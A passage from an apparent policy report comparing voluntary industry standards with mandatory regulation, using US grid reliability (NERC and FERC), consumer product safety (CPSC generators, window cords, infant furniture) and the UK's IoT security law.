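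NERC's standards had been mandatory in Ontario since May 2002, but that gave the province limited protection from a failure that began in Ohio, where the standards were voluntary. Large parts of Ontario lost power.

The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was that governments make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, with penalties. The Task Force also proposed funding NERC through a surcharge on electricity transmission. NERC's budget of $13 million a year came from regional councils, which collected dues from the companies NERC was supposed to oversee, and the Task Force thought this compromised NERC's independence. It blamed the weakness of the standards at least as much on the companies that drafted and voted on them as on NERC.

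### Readiness audits and Version 0

In 2004, without waiting for Congress to act, NERC began to audit the readiness of the organizations that ran the grid. Most were control areas, which balanced supply and demand in their own territories, and the rest were reliability coordinators, which watched over wider regions. "Readiness" meant an operator's ability to do its job, which is different from an industry's readiness for regulation. For example, the auditors of Hydro-Québec's transmission company assessed how prepared it was to meet its reliability responsibilities and looked for strengths and areas for improvement (NERC, 2005). The New York operator's audit covered topics such as tree clearance around power lines and the requirements of nuclear power plants (NERC, 2004). The audited organization was responsible for acting on the findings.

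The audit teams included experts from outside the region under review, and FERC sent its own staff. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NERC Begins Reliability Audits, Congress Remains Gridlocked* reported that FERC was setting up a 30-person reliability division for this work. FERC was therefore building expertise before it had legal authority to enforce reliability standards.

Progress was slow at first. By 29 September 2004, NERC had audited only 35 of 145 control areas and four of 18 reliability coordinators, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *FERC Chair Slams*. FERC's commissioners complained about the lack of urgency and accused the auditors of playing down poor performers' failures. By the end of the year, NERC had audited 61 control areas and six coordinators and made 643 recommendations, nearly ten for each organization. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's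 *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) confirmed action on at least 259 of them, or 40%. Some of the rest may have been minor or slow to carry out, but nobody could compel an operator to act on the serious ones.

NERC was also rewriting its rules. Its operating policies had mixed requirements, worded with "shall", and advice, worded with "should". In June 2004 its board adopted a plan to restate the existing material in clear, enforceable terms, and by November NERC had turned it into 90 measurable standards called Version 0. The board adopted them in February 2005 and they took effect on 1 April, though compliance was still voluntary. NERC could finish in under a year because it was mostly restating rules that companies already knew, but this left weak rules in place. Version 0 included a standard on trees, for example, but NERC and the regulators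 considered it preliminary, and the board did not adopt a full one until February 2006.

In the meantime, NERC and FERC tried to improve voluntary compliance. NERC began to name violators in its report for the third quarter of 2004, which listed 57 violations. The next report listed 210. Knowledge Problem's *NERC Compliance and the Scarlet Letter* warned against reading this as a surge, because NERC checked some standards only once a year. NERC also had a procedure for calculating the penalty a violator would have paid if penalties had existed. In April 2004, FERC announced that it would interpret "good utility practice", a phrase in the standard terms for using transmission lines, to include compliance with NERC's standards. But FERC did not have authority over every company on the grid, so a full set of binding rules still required a new law.

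### The Energy Policy Act and FERC's powers

The *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, signed on 8 August, required FERC to certify a single electric reliability organization to write and enforce standards for the US high-voltage grid outside Alaska and Hawaii. First and Faugust found that Congress had adopted NERC's 1999 text almost word for word. The blackout created political pressure to act, and Congress could respond quickly because the industry had already settled most of its disagreements over the text. The FAA has no equivalent draft for spaceflight.

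NERC modeled the arrangement on the self-regulatory bodies of the US securities industry, and a similar one is now proposed for frontier AI. The industry body drafts each standard and files it with FERC, which may approve it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to the body's technical expertise, but not on questions of competition, where companies might use a safety rule to disadvantage a rival. FERC sends rejected standards back to the body for more work, and can also order the body to write or change a standard to address a specific problem.

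To qualify, the body had to be independent of the companies it regulated while giving them fair representation. It also needed fair procedures for imposing penalties. NERC was the only applicant, and FERC certified it on 20 July 2006. FERC required NERC to assess its own performance after three years and then every five years. If NERC failed to correct serious shortcomings, FERC could begin proceedings to withdraw the certification. NERC delegated day-to-day enforcement to eight regional bodies, which it supervised. FERC can also enforce the standards directly, and fines can reach $1 million a day.

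### Order 693

The standards had long been in use, but they were not ready to be enforced. In May 2006, FERC published its staff's review of NERC's proposed standards (FERC, 2006). Common faults included ambiguous wording, doubtful technical adequacy and poor measures of non-compliance. Staff also objected to "fill-in-the-blank" standards, which left regional organizations to supply the actual criteria. In November, NERC revised 20 standards, mainly by adding ways to measure compliance, without changing what they required companies to do.

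FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), known as Order 693, contains its decision on the 107 standards then before it:

| FERC's decision | Standards |
|---|---|
| Approved, with no order for significant improvement | 27 |
| Approved, with an order for significant improvement | 56 |
| Left pending until NERC provided more information | 24 |
| Total | 107 |

After nearly 40 years of work by NERC, only about a quarter of the standards were acceptable largely as they stood. FERC reasoned that companies were already following most of the flawed standards voluntarily. Rejecting them would have left no standard in place while NERC wrote a better one. By approving them and ordering changes, FERC made the existing level of protection compulsory and then tried to raise it.

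A regulator can do this only if the industry already follows a set of standards, the law allows the regulator to order changes, and the regulator is willing to enforce standards it knows are imperfect. FERC had guarded against weak standards by requiring more than the "lowest common denominator" that companies could agree on. It did not dictate exact changes to the 56 standards, and NERC could propose an alternative if it explained why the alternative would work at least as well.

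The order also dealt with how much detail a standard needs. Some companies had argued that standards should specify what to achieve and let operators choose the method. FERC accepted this for limited situations, but thought that a standard without any method could leave companies unsure of their duties and be hard to enforce. FERC was less favorable to purely performance-based rules than the FAA was in its part 23 rewrite. Companies on a shared grid also need to act in compatible ways.

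FERC eased companies into enforcement. It told NERC and the regional bodies to focus on the most serious violations during an initial period. It also kept NERC's existing definition of the grid and NERC's register of companies, so each company would know whether a standard applied to it. This mattered because the law covered many organizations that FERC had never regulated. The standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, three years and ten months after the blackout. FERC reaffirmed the order in July.

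### What changed after 2007

Enforcement brought much more systematic checking. Regional bodies carried out about 150 on-site compliance audits in 2008, according to NERC's annual report, and NERC staff oversaw 83 of them. In 2004, NERC conducted 67 readiness audits but had no power to penalize what it found. The number of violations is harder to interpret because it depends on how many rules apply, how hard auditors look, and how companies behave.

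The standards improved more slowly. In 2013 FERC found that NERC had dealt with many of its orders for changes, but more than 150 were still outstanding. FERC withdrew 41, judging that doing so would have little or no effect on reliability. A regulator that approves flawed standards therefore risks leaving some of the flaws in place for years. *FERC Audit Slams NERC Practices* (Maize, 2012) describes an audit in which FERC staff found that NERC still emphasized the voluntary approach of its past.

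Others objected that enforcement had become too rigid and generated paperwork. First and Faugust, FERC lawyers writing in their own names, call the early process "rigorous to a fault" and describe a time "when every violation demanded a novel". If a trivial lapse requires a long file, engineers and auditors have less time for serious risks. The problem began before enforcement. In 2004 the Task Force criticized NERC's standards for often being administrative and technical instead of focused on results. Once such standards became law, companies had to prove they had complied with the administrative parts too.

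FERC and NERC responded by cutting requirements and changing how they enforced the rest. In 2012 FERC invited proposals to retire requirements that did little for reliability or duplicated others, and in 2013 it approved a set of retirements on those grounds. NERC moved toward risk-based enforcement, with simpler handling of lesser violations. First and Faugust (2025) judge that the system became more flexible while keeping meaningful federal oversight. They base this on 20 years of FERC decisions, which are better evidence of how oversight developed than of its effect on the power supply.

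Major blackouts, like spaceflight accidents, are too rare to settle that question. NERC's timeline lists four in the 38 years after 1965, or one every nine and a half years. If the rules made no difference and blackouts kept occurring at random at that rate, the chance of ten years without one would be e^(−10/9.5), or about 35%. It would take more than 28 years without a major blackout to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The weather, the mix of power plants and the threat of cyberattacks would also change over that time, so a fall in the rate would not prove that the rules had caused it.

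Smaller failures provide evidence sooner. After the blackout, transmission companies began to report every quarter on contacts between trees and live power lines. The reports for 2004 and 2005, when the standards were still voluntary, showed that these contacts continued in many areas of both the eastern and western grids. NERC expected to be able to identify trends once it had more years of data.

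## Consumer product safety in the United States

For consumer products, Congress has specified how good a voluntary standard must be to make a binding rule unnecessary, which the laws on spaceflight and electricity do not do. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, oversees thousands of types of household goods. Since 1981 it has had to rely on an industry's own standard, instead of writing a rule, if following the standard would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. In most instances, CPSC must therefore defer to standards drafted mainly by industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*.

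### The adequacy and compliance conditions

In 1981 Congress replaced the statutory procedure for developing federal product standards with a duty to rely on voluntary ones, according to amendment notes on CustomsMobile. Under section 2056(b) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "shall rely upon voluntary consumer product safety standards" whenever compliance with them would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and "substantial compliance" is likely. CPSC must also monitor whether companies follow the standards it relies on.

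The test can also stop a rule that CPSC has begun to write. Under section 2058 of the U.S. Code, the agency "shall terminate any proceeding" on a risk if someone responds to its notice with an existing standard that meets both conditions. To issue a rule despite a voluntary standard, CPSC must find that the standard fails at least one condition. It must also find that the rule is reasonably necessary, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that it is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk adequately.

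The FAA treated agreed standards, and companies' compliance with them, as signs that the spaceflight industry was becoming ready for regulation. For CPSC, both are reasons not to regulate. Under the 1981 test, the agency has to prove that a rule is necessary.

CPSC judges adequacy by studying how people get hurt and whether a product that met the standard would have prevented those injuries. It collects injury reports from a sample of about 100 hospitals, investigates deaths, and tests or simulates products. It judges compliance mainly by estimating the share of products sold that meet the standard, using market research and surveys of manufacturers. Congress did not set numerical thresholds for "substantial" compliance or for "adequately" reducing the risk of injury.

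### Portable generators

Portable generators supply electricity during power cuts, and their engines can emit carbon monoxide at hundreds of times the rate of a gasoline car. The gas has no smell or color and can kill within minutes if someone runs a generator in a garage or basement. CPSC's proposed rule, *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023), reports at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 to 2021, an average of 74 a year. The average for 2017 to 2019 was 85.

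CPSC began the rulemaking in December 2006 and spent most of the next decade on research, including a low-emission prototype and tests in the garage of a test house. In November 2016 it proposed limits that would have cut emissions by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the largest.

Industry standards with their own carbon monoxide requirements soon followed CPSC's proposal. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing and standards organization, had set up a panel on generators in 2002 but did not publish its requirements until January 2018, less than 14 months after the proposal. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) started work in late 2016 and published its standard, G300, in April 2018. This timing fits the FAA's view that companies write standards faster when they expect a rule.

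But CPSC then took until February 2022 to decide whether the new standards made its rule unnecessary. Its staff worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to estimate how many of 511 people who died from 2004 to 2012 would still have died if the generators had met each standard. They ran about 140,000 simulations, covering 37 models of houses, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather.

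| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on carbon monoxide emissions | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Shuts off at a ten-minute average of | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shuts off at a single reading of | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Expected deaths, out of 511 | 0.04 | 68.5 |
| Estimated share of generators complying in 2022 | 5% | 30% (including the 5% that also met UL's emission limit) |

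If every portable generator complied, G300 would prevent about 87% of carbon monoxide deaths and UL 2201 about 100%, but in 2022 only about 25% of generators met G300 and 5% met UL 2201. If all generators in use had matched that mix, and people misused complying and non-complying models equally often, about 27% of the deaths would have been prevented (25% × 0.866 + 5% × 1.00). The real figure would be lower because many people still own older models.

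CPSC found that G300 failed both conditions. Applied to all 1,332 deaths, the simulations implied that about 184 people, or roughly ten a year, would still have died if every generator had met G300. The statute does not define how large a reduction is adequate. The simulations may also overstate G300's benefit, since they assumed that the shut-off worked. Generators running outdoors, whose fumes can drift into a house without building up around the sensor, caused 2% of the simulated deaths but 6% of the deaths in CPSC's full record.

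The association disputed the compliance figure, telling CPSC that more than 68% of the generators its members were shipping at the end of 2022 met the G300 shut-off requirement. CPSC replied that members were a small fraction of manufacturers, although they accounted for a substantial share of sales. If both estimates are right and cover the same period, members made at most 44% of the generators sold (30% ÷ 68%). A regulator that wants to apply the compliance condition therefore needs good data on companies outside the trade association.

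In April 2023 CPSC proposed a rule that combined UL's emission limit with G300's requirements for a durable, tamper-resistant shut-off system. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 2,148 deaths over 30 years and bring more than $7 in benefits for every $1 of cost. The manufacturers objected in PGMA's *Portable Generator Manufacturers’ Association Voices Concerns Over Proposed Regulatory Changes* that the changes could push exhaust temperatures above 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit and cause fires. They also expected higher prices and shortages. In December 2023 the association published a new edition of G300 with lower shut-off thresholds, as Industrial Supply's *Revised ANSI/PGMA standard reduces CO risks* reported. The new edition applies to generators made from 1 January 2025, according to Walls & Ceilings.

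The rule is still a proposal, almost 20 years after CPSC began work on it. According to CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, whose entries date from November 2025, staff were assessing whether to adopt the UL and PGMA standards, and CPSC planned to publish a notice in May 2026 releasing injury data. In its 2026 hurricane-season advice, CPSC directed buyers to models certified to the 2023 editions of the two voluntary standards.

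### Window-covering cords

Young children can strangle themselves on the cords that raise and lower blinds. CPSC counted at least 209 deaths and near-misses among children aged eight or under from 2009 to 2021, according to the federal appeals court decision *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2023). The manufacturers' association, WCMA, adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 and has revised it seven times. The 2018 edition eliminated most accessible cords on stock products, which factories largely finish before sale, but still allowed them on custom products, which make up 44% of units sold.

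The dispute was about whether the standard was adequate, not whether companies complied with it. WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* states that the association's members had always treated the standard as mandatory and that CPSC acknowledged substantial compliance. CPSC found that buyers of custom blinds could choose a cord in place of the safer default, and that some cords were long enough to wrap around a child's neck. Some blinds used a continuous loop of cord, which a separate device had to hold taut against the wall. Buyers could leave that device uninstalled, and several injuries involved loops with the device in place.

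In November 2022 the commissioners unanimously approved a rule that required custom window coverings to have no cords, inaccessible cords or cords no longer than eight inches. It gave companies 180 days to comply. The manufacturers sued, and a court suspended the rule before it took effect.

On 12 September 2023 the court set the rule aside. It upheld CPSC's finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate, and rejected the complaint that CPSC should have considered the association's 2022 revision earlier, because the revision was still a draft when CPSC proposed the rule. But it found three other faults:

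- CPSC had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of benefits. It could not tell whether the covering was stock or custom in 123 of the 209 cases, and manufacturers had no proper chance to challenge the data.
- It had estimated costs from prices in two retailers' online catalogs, which listed almost entirely stock products. Custom coverings are more expensive on average and can cost as much as $5,000.
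- It had chosen the 180-day deadline on the word of one manufacturer. At least 401 commenters called the deadline unworkable, and CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years, depending on the product.

CPSC thus lost the rule even though it had won the argument about the voluntary standard. The dispute over the deadline was about how soon companies could change their products, a kind of readiness that the 1981 test leaves out. CPSC staff had advised that a later deadline would reduce safety only slightly, because most unsafe blinds already in homes would take years to wear out.

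The rule covered new products, so even if it had taken effect on time, it might not have prevented the death of a two-year-old in July 2023, which the Consumer Federation of America cites as evidence that children kept dying after the manufacturers sued. Because older products stay in use, injury data are also a poor measure of a new standard. WCMA complained that CPSC's records did not show the age of the custom coverings involved, so nobody could use the records to tell whether recent editions of the standard had worked.

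On the day CPSC published the rule that the court later set aside, it also published *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022), which relies on section 15(j) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. That section allows CPSC to treat products without a readily observable safety feature as hazardous if voluntary standards address the feature and have reduced injuries, and if products substantially comply with those standards. Section 15(j) therefore requires the substantial compliance that helps to block an ordinary rule.

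The listing covers stock products that fail the 2018 standard's requirements for operating cords, and both stock and custom products that fail its requirements for inner cords and labels (CPSC, *Window Coverings 15j Rule FAQs*). In its 2026 operating plan, CPSC planned to use section 15(j) again for custom coverings, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Section 15(j) is quicker than an ordinary rule, but it can only bring the remaining companies up to a standard that most already follow.

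### Faster routes for infant products and furniture

Congress has repeatedly bypassed its own general test. The U.S. Code (2022) has separate provisions for toys, drywall, fuel containers, button batteries and clothing storage furniture. It also bans crib bumpers and inclined sleepers for infants.

The broadest exception is a 2008 law, the *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act*, which covers durable products for infants and toddlers, such as cribs and high chairs. CPSC must assess the voluntary standards for these products with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent experts, then issue binding standards that are "substantially the same as" the voluntary ones, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. It does not have to show that the voluntary standard is inadequate or that companies ignore it, and it does not have to make the findings on costs required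 for an ordinary product rule. Congress told CPSC to start within a year and to cover at least two product categories every six months.

In 2011, Congress added a way to keep these rules current. When a standards body revises a standard that CPSC has made binding, the body notifies the agency. The revision becomes binding 180 days later unless CPSC decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. In 2026, CPSC used this process to update its rules for portable hook-on chairs and toddler beds. Binding rules can therefore keep pace with voluntary standards, but the process gives standards bodies considerable influence over the content of the law.

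The STURDY Act of December 2022 set criteria in advance for a voluntary standard on dressers and similar furniture that can tip over onto children. The standard had to protect children up to 72 months old, and its tests had to simulate the weight of children up to 60 pounds. The tests also had to reflect real use, including carpeted floors, full drawers, several drawers open at once and the force of a child pulling or climbing. If a standard met the criteria, CPSC had to adopt its performance requirements as a binding rule.

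ASTM International published a revised standard in early 2023. CPSC adopted it that spring in place of a rule it had written itself in November 2022. The new requirements took effect on 1 September 2023, about eight months after Congress passed the Act. The process moved quickly partly because ASTM and CPSC had already worked on furniture stability for years. The Act's criteria also let CPSC check the standard's text against set requirements instead of judging whether the standard would "adequately" reduce injuries. And CPSC no longer had to forecast voluntary compliance, since the standard would bind every manufacturer.

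### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The 1981 test does not consider the regulator's capacity, which shrank in 2025. President Trump removed CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May. The two remaining Republicans then voted to delegate almost all of the commission's powers to its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, and one of them resigned in August. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* notes that no court had ruled on whether the delegation was lawful. It also reports a 2026 budget request for 459 staff, down from about 545 in 2024, and a proposal to move CPSC's work into the health department, which would require an act of Congress.

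The CPSC normally needs three commissioners for a quorum (Mondaq, *No Quorum No More*, 2026), and Peter Feldman was the only one for about a year. Two new members restored the quorum on 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Two weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the 2025 dismissals of CPSC members (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). In November, President Trump nominated Feldman to be permanent chairman and to serve another seven-year term as a commissioner (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner*, 2026).

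CPSC now puts less emphasis on new rules. Its 2026 operating plan included only three new product standards, one of them for generators. Product Safety Letter's *Trumka Faults CPSC for Taking Non-Independent Stance* (2026) reported that Richard Trumka, one of the dismissed commissioners, argued that rules on generators, table saws, duster sprays and furnaces had been ready in 2025. CPSC has since withdrawn the proposals on table saws and duster sprays. In *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*, Feldman defended a new policy of sending major rules for White House review, which he said would make them legally durable without delaying them. Even with Feldman as its only commissioner, CPSC was able to use the simpler procedure for infant products to issue updates for hook-on chairs and toddler beds.

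### How much delay the test causes

Critics say the test leaves people exposed to known dangers while CPSC evaluates industry standards. An analysis by ProPublica, NBC News and the Texas Tribune found that more than 300 people died of carbon monoxide poisoning from generators in the four years after the 2016 proposal (*U.S. plans new safety rules to crack down on carbon monoxide poisoning*, Texas Tribune, 2022). A rule would have saved only some of them, since older generators would have stayed in use.

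The test also explains only part of the 20-year delay. For the first decade, CPSC had no voluntary standards with comparable carbon monoxide requirements to defer to. The test was the main reason nearly four years passed between G300's publication and the staff's assessment of it. Since 2023, CPSC has lost most of its commissioners and has also had to prepare its injury data for release, a step whose omission contributed to the window-cord rule's failure. Industry can still prolong the process by revising a standard whenever a rule is close. PGMA and WCMA both revised their standards after CPSC proposed a rule. The revisions improved safety but gave CPSC more to evaluate.

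Supporters reply that voluntary standards cost less and adapt faster than federal rules. Federal rules can become outdated. In September 2026, the CPSC removed a standard that applied only to bicycle helmets made between 1995 and 1999, and a 1977 warning requirement for aerosols containing chemicals that have largely disappeared from the market (CPSC 2026). But the infant-product law shows that a binding rule can follow revisions to a voluntary standard. The need to keep standards current is therefore a stronger reason to base binding rules on them than to leave them voluntary.

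The cost argument against a binding rule is weak for generators, because CPSC estimated seven dollars in benefits for each dollar spent. It is stronger for the batteries in electric bicycles and scooters. CPSC staff found that existing standards for these batteries were also insufficient and compliance too low, but they estimated that a rule would cost $155 million a year and bring benefits of between $100 million and $580 million, so it might cost more than it saves.

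One alternative CPSC has listed for generators is to require every model to meet either UL 2201 or the 2023 edition of G300. This would bind companies outside the association without forcing its members to accept the emission limit they oppose. But it would probably save fewer lives than the full proposal, because generators could still meet the rule with a shut-off alone.

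## Connected devices in the United Kingdom

When British ministers considered regulating internet-connected products, they asked whether voluntary measures would deal with the risk and whether companies would adopt them, much the same questions that Congress had set for CPSC. They also had a yearly public count of how many manufacturers followed one of the main guidelines, a kind of evidence CPSC often lacked. The count was low, and ministers used it to argue for a law.

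Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) products include cameras, televisions, baby monitors and door locks. Many left the factory with the same username and password, such as "admin". In 2016 malware called Mirai used a list of common passwords to take over cameras and routers. That October, attackers used about 100,000 of these devices to overload Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic to websites, and knocked Twitter, Amazon and Netflix offline.

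### The 2018 Code and the European standard

On 1 November 2016 the government set a target for most online products coming into use to be "secure by default" by 2021. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018) with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The code's 13 guidelines mostly describe outcomes, such as communicating securely and making it easy for consumers to delete personal data.

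A government department wrote the Code, so it was not a voluntary consensus standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into an industry standard, publishing a technical specification in February 2019 and the full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, 20 months after the final Code. The standard has 13 sets of provisions that match the Code's, with more guidance and a better basis for assessing products. Starting from a government text probably saved time. The American spaceflight committee, by contrast, had to begin by deciding which standards to write.

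DCMS asked manufacturers to start with three guidelines: no default passwords, a way to report security flaws, and software updates. NCSC argued that these would make the most difference and suited every type of device. The other ten guidelines achieve little if nobody can report a flaw and owners don't know whether their device still receives updates.

### The yearly count of disclosure policies

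In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company explains how outsiders can report a security flaw and what it will do with the report. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has tracked these policies since 2018. Researchers at the consultancy Copper Horse identify the manufacturers of best-selling connected products at large retailers around the world and check whether each has a public policy. The sample has grown from 332 manufacturers to 491. The latest survey, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), found that 199 of the 491 had a policy.

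| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Stage of UK policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Code of Practice |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI specification; consultation on regulation |
| 2020 | 18.9% | EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill enters Parliament |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act becomes law |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Detailed regulations |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Rules take effect in April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | First full calendar year of the rules |

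The fall in 2023 coincided with a large expansion of the sample. New entrants also lower the share of manufacturers with a policy. Of the 68 manufacturers added in 2025, 16 (24%) had one, compared with 183 (43%) of the 423 that stayed in the sample. With so many new companies, the industry's average can stay low even while established manufacturers improve.

Ministers used the 2020 result in their case for legislation, and the UK government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Bill product security factsheet* gives it as "1 in 5 manufacturers". This indicator has practical advantages over the FAA's 22 for spaceflight because it has a unit and a time series, and anyone can check it using the data Copper Horse publishes. The government never stated what share would have made a law unnecessary, although 19% two years after the Code was low enough that it hardly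 needed to.

The result depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* surveyed 75 makers of popular connected devices and found that only 28% lacked an easily found security contact. The result also depends on which guideline the researchers choose. The consumer group Which? examined 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021. About 90% had no default password, but only four products (1.6%) came with clear information on how long updates would last.

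### Why companies did not follow the Code

Only three manufacturers publicly pledged to follow the Code, according to DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the impact assessment for the law. That is under 2% of the 170 UK manufacturers that DCMS counted as affected by the law. Some others may have followed parts of the Code without pledging.

DCMS blamed the market for weak device security. Security costs money, and a manufacturer that delays a product to make it more secure may lose sales to a faster rival. Buyers can't easily tell which products are secure. In one survey, 72% of the consumers who did not rank security among their top four considerations said they expected it to be built in already. When criminals use a hijacked camera to attack a website, neither the camera's maker nor its owner pays for most of the damage.

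Manufacturers interviewed for *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), generally found the requirements straightforward, except for the one on update periods. This suggests that difficulty did not cause the low uptake of the guidelines. If it had, a law would have been premature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect* reports that many manufacturers told the government they would rather be regulated than compete on security. Like the American power companies, they could accept a cost more easily if their competitors had to bear it too.

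The government had first considered labels. For its 2019 consultation, the UK government's *Secure by Design Consultation Stage Regulatory Impact Assessment* costed a compulsory label showing whether a product met the three priority guidelines. By 2021 DCMS preferred to make the guidelines themselves compulsory. It compared three options over ten years:

| Option | Central estimate of cost | Central estimate of net benefit | Range of net benefit |
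|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | £24.6 million | £3.7 million | −£28.4 million to £140.1 million |
| Compulsory label | £142.5 million | £1.06 billion | −£446.3 million to £6.44 billion |
| Compulsory security requirements | £212 million | £6.81 billion | £379.4 million to £16.43 billion |

These figures rest on bold assumptions. DCMS assumed that only companies already meeting the requirements would use a voluntary label, which largely explains that option's poor result. It also assumed that compulsory requirements would halve cybercrime incidents involving these products. But if benefits are proportional to the reduction in incidents, a reduction of about 1.5% would be enough to cover the third option's central cost estimate (£212 million ÷ £7,019.5 million × 50%).

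### The 2022 Act and its three requirements

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 lets ministers set security requirements through regulations, so they can add requirements without a new Act. The 2023 regulations cover the same subjects as the Code's three priority guidelines, but two of the duties are narrower.

| Subject | 2018 Code | 2023 regulations |
|---|---|---|
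| Passwords | Unique, with no universal factory default | Unique, not guessable and not based on a simple counter |
| Security flaws | A public contact, and timely action on reports | A public contact, and published times for acknowledging reports and giving progress updates |
| Software updates | Secure, timely updates and a published support period | A published minimum support period |

The password requirement changes the product itself, while the other two mainly require companies to publish information. A manufacturer must state how long it will provide updates, but the regulations set no minimum period.

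Companies knew broadly what the law would cover years before they saw the final text. DCMS named the three priorities in 2018, consulted on regulation in 2019 and sought views on detailed proposals in 2020. The Bill entered Parliament in November 2021 and became law in December 2022. Ministers made the regulations in September 2023, and these took effect on 29 April 2024. Companies therefore had about seven months to prepare for the final requirements, not much longer than the 180 days that American window-blind manufacturers successfully challenged in court.

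Timing was the most prominent complaint in DSIT's study. The law applies to products "made available" to customers after the start date, including stock already in warehouses and shops, so companies feared having to scrap goods they could not bring into compliance. Some were also unsure which Bluetooth products the law covered. But respondents welcomed the decision to phase in a few requirements from a standard they already knew.

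Manufacturers, importers and retailers all have duties. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, and third-party verification is not compulsory. If they meet the relevant provisions of EN 303 645, the law presumes that they comply with the matching requirements, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 a day for a continuing breach. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinizes government impact assessments, gives the expected direct cost to business as £21.8 million a year in its opinion *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023).

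### Compliance since April 2024

DSIT's contractors surveyed manufacturers in the months before the start date. Of the 33 that took part, 58% already gave a security contact for all their products, 52% met the password requirement and 27% published update periods. At least 85% expected to meet each requirement in time. These figures probably overstate the industry's readiness, because the contractors had identified 394 manufacturers and some declined to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply. When the contractors checked the public information of 70 companies, they found evidence of a compliant way to report flaws at only 24.

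The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, enforces the law. In the first year, OPSS (2025) assessed 82 products and found that 75% of those within the law's scope failed to comply in some respect. It also checked 152 manufacturers' disclosure policies and had to advise more than half of the manufacturers about the requirements. OPSS chose particular types of product, such as home and children's devices, so the 75% figure may not represent the whole market. The figure also counts serious security failures and missing information together.

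Two years after the start date, OPSS was still relying mainly on advice. In the second year, it completed more than 100 product assessments and checked over 200 disclosure policies, but published no overall compliance rate. It described its work as supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement". The formal actions it listed for October 2025 to March 2026 concern construction products, toys and foaming soap, and none were taken under the 2022 Act.

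The Foundation's count does not show a clear jump after the law took effect. The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. The larger sample makes the later growth look slower than it was, and the survey is global, so it includes companies that may not sell in Britain. Panesar and colleagues project that, at the current rate, every manufacturer would have a policy by about 2040, though they expect new EU rules to speed this up.

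The law's influence is easier to see in what the policies contain. UK law requires a timetable for responding to reports. The number of manufacturers with both a policy and a timetable rose from 97 in 2024 to 136 in 2025, and 20 companies went from having neither to having both. In the 2025 survey, 86% of manufacturers of popular connected products at UK retailers had a policy, compared with 78% at American retailers and 77% at those in continental Europe. The American share was 45% a year earlier, but some of that rise may come from dropping less popular brands, because the researchers now count at most 15 manufacturers per retailer.

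The government began an interim review of the law in 2026. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) announced a meeting on 14 August at which officials would ask businesses about costs, effects on consumers and how Britain should respond to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The EU act is much broader than the British law and applies in full from December 2027. Departments are supposed to complete a post-implementation review within five years of introducing a regulation, but RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) describes a "huge backlog" of these reviews across government.

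Ministers have not yet used their power to go beyond the first three requirements. The UK government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, still listed only those three in August 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reported in July that the UK might extend the Act to devices sold to businesses, which would widen its coverage without necessarily adding requirements. Starting with a few easy provisions got a law into force, but it left ten of the Code's 13 guidelines voluntary and set no timetable for making them binding.

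### Disclosure policies and actual security

Copper Horse calls a missing disclosure policy an "insecurity canary". This is reasonable, because a company that has not done something this simple may well have neglected harder work that outsiders cannot see. But having a policy doesn't show that a company's products are secure.

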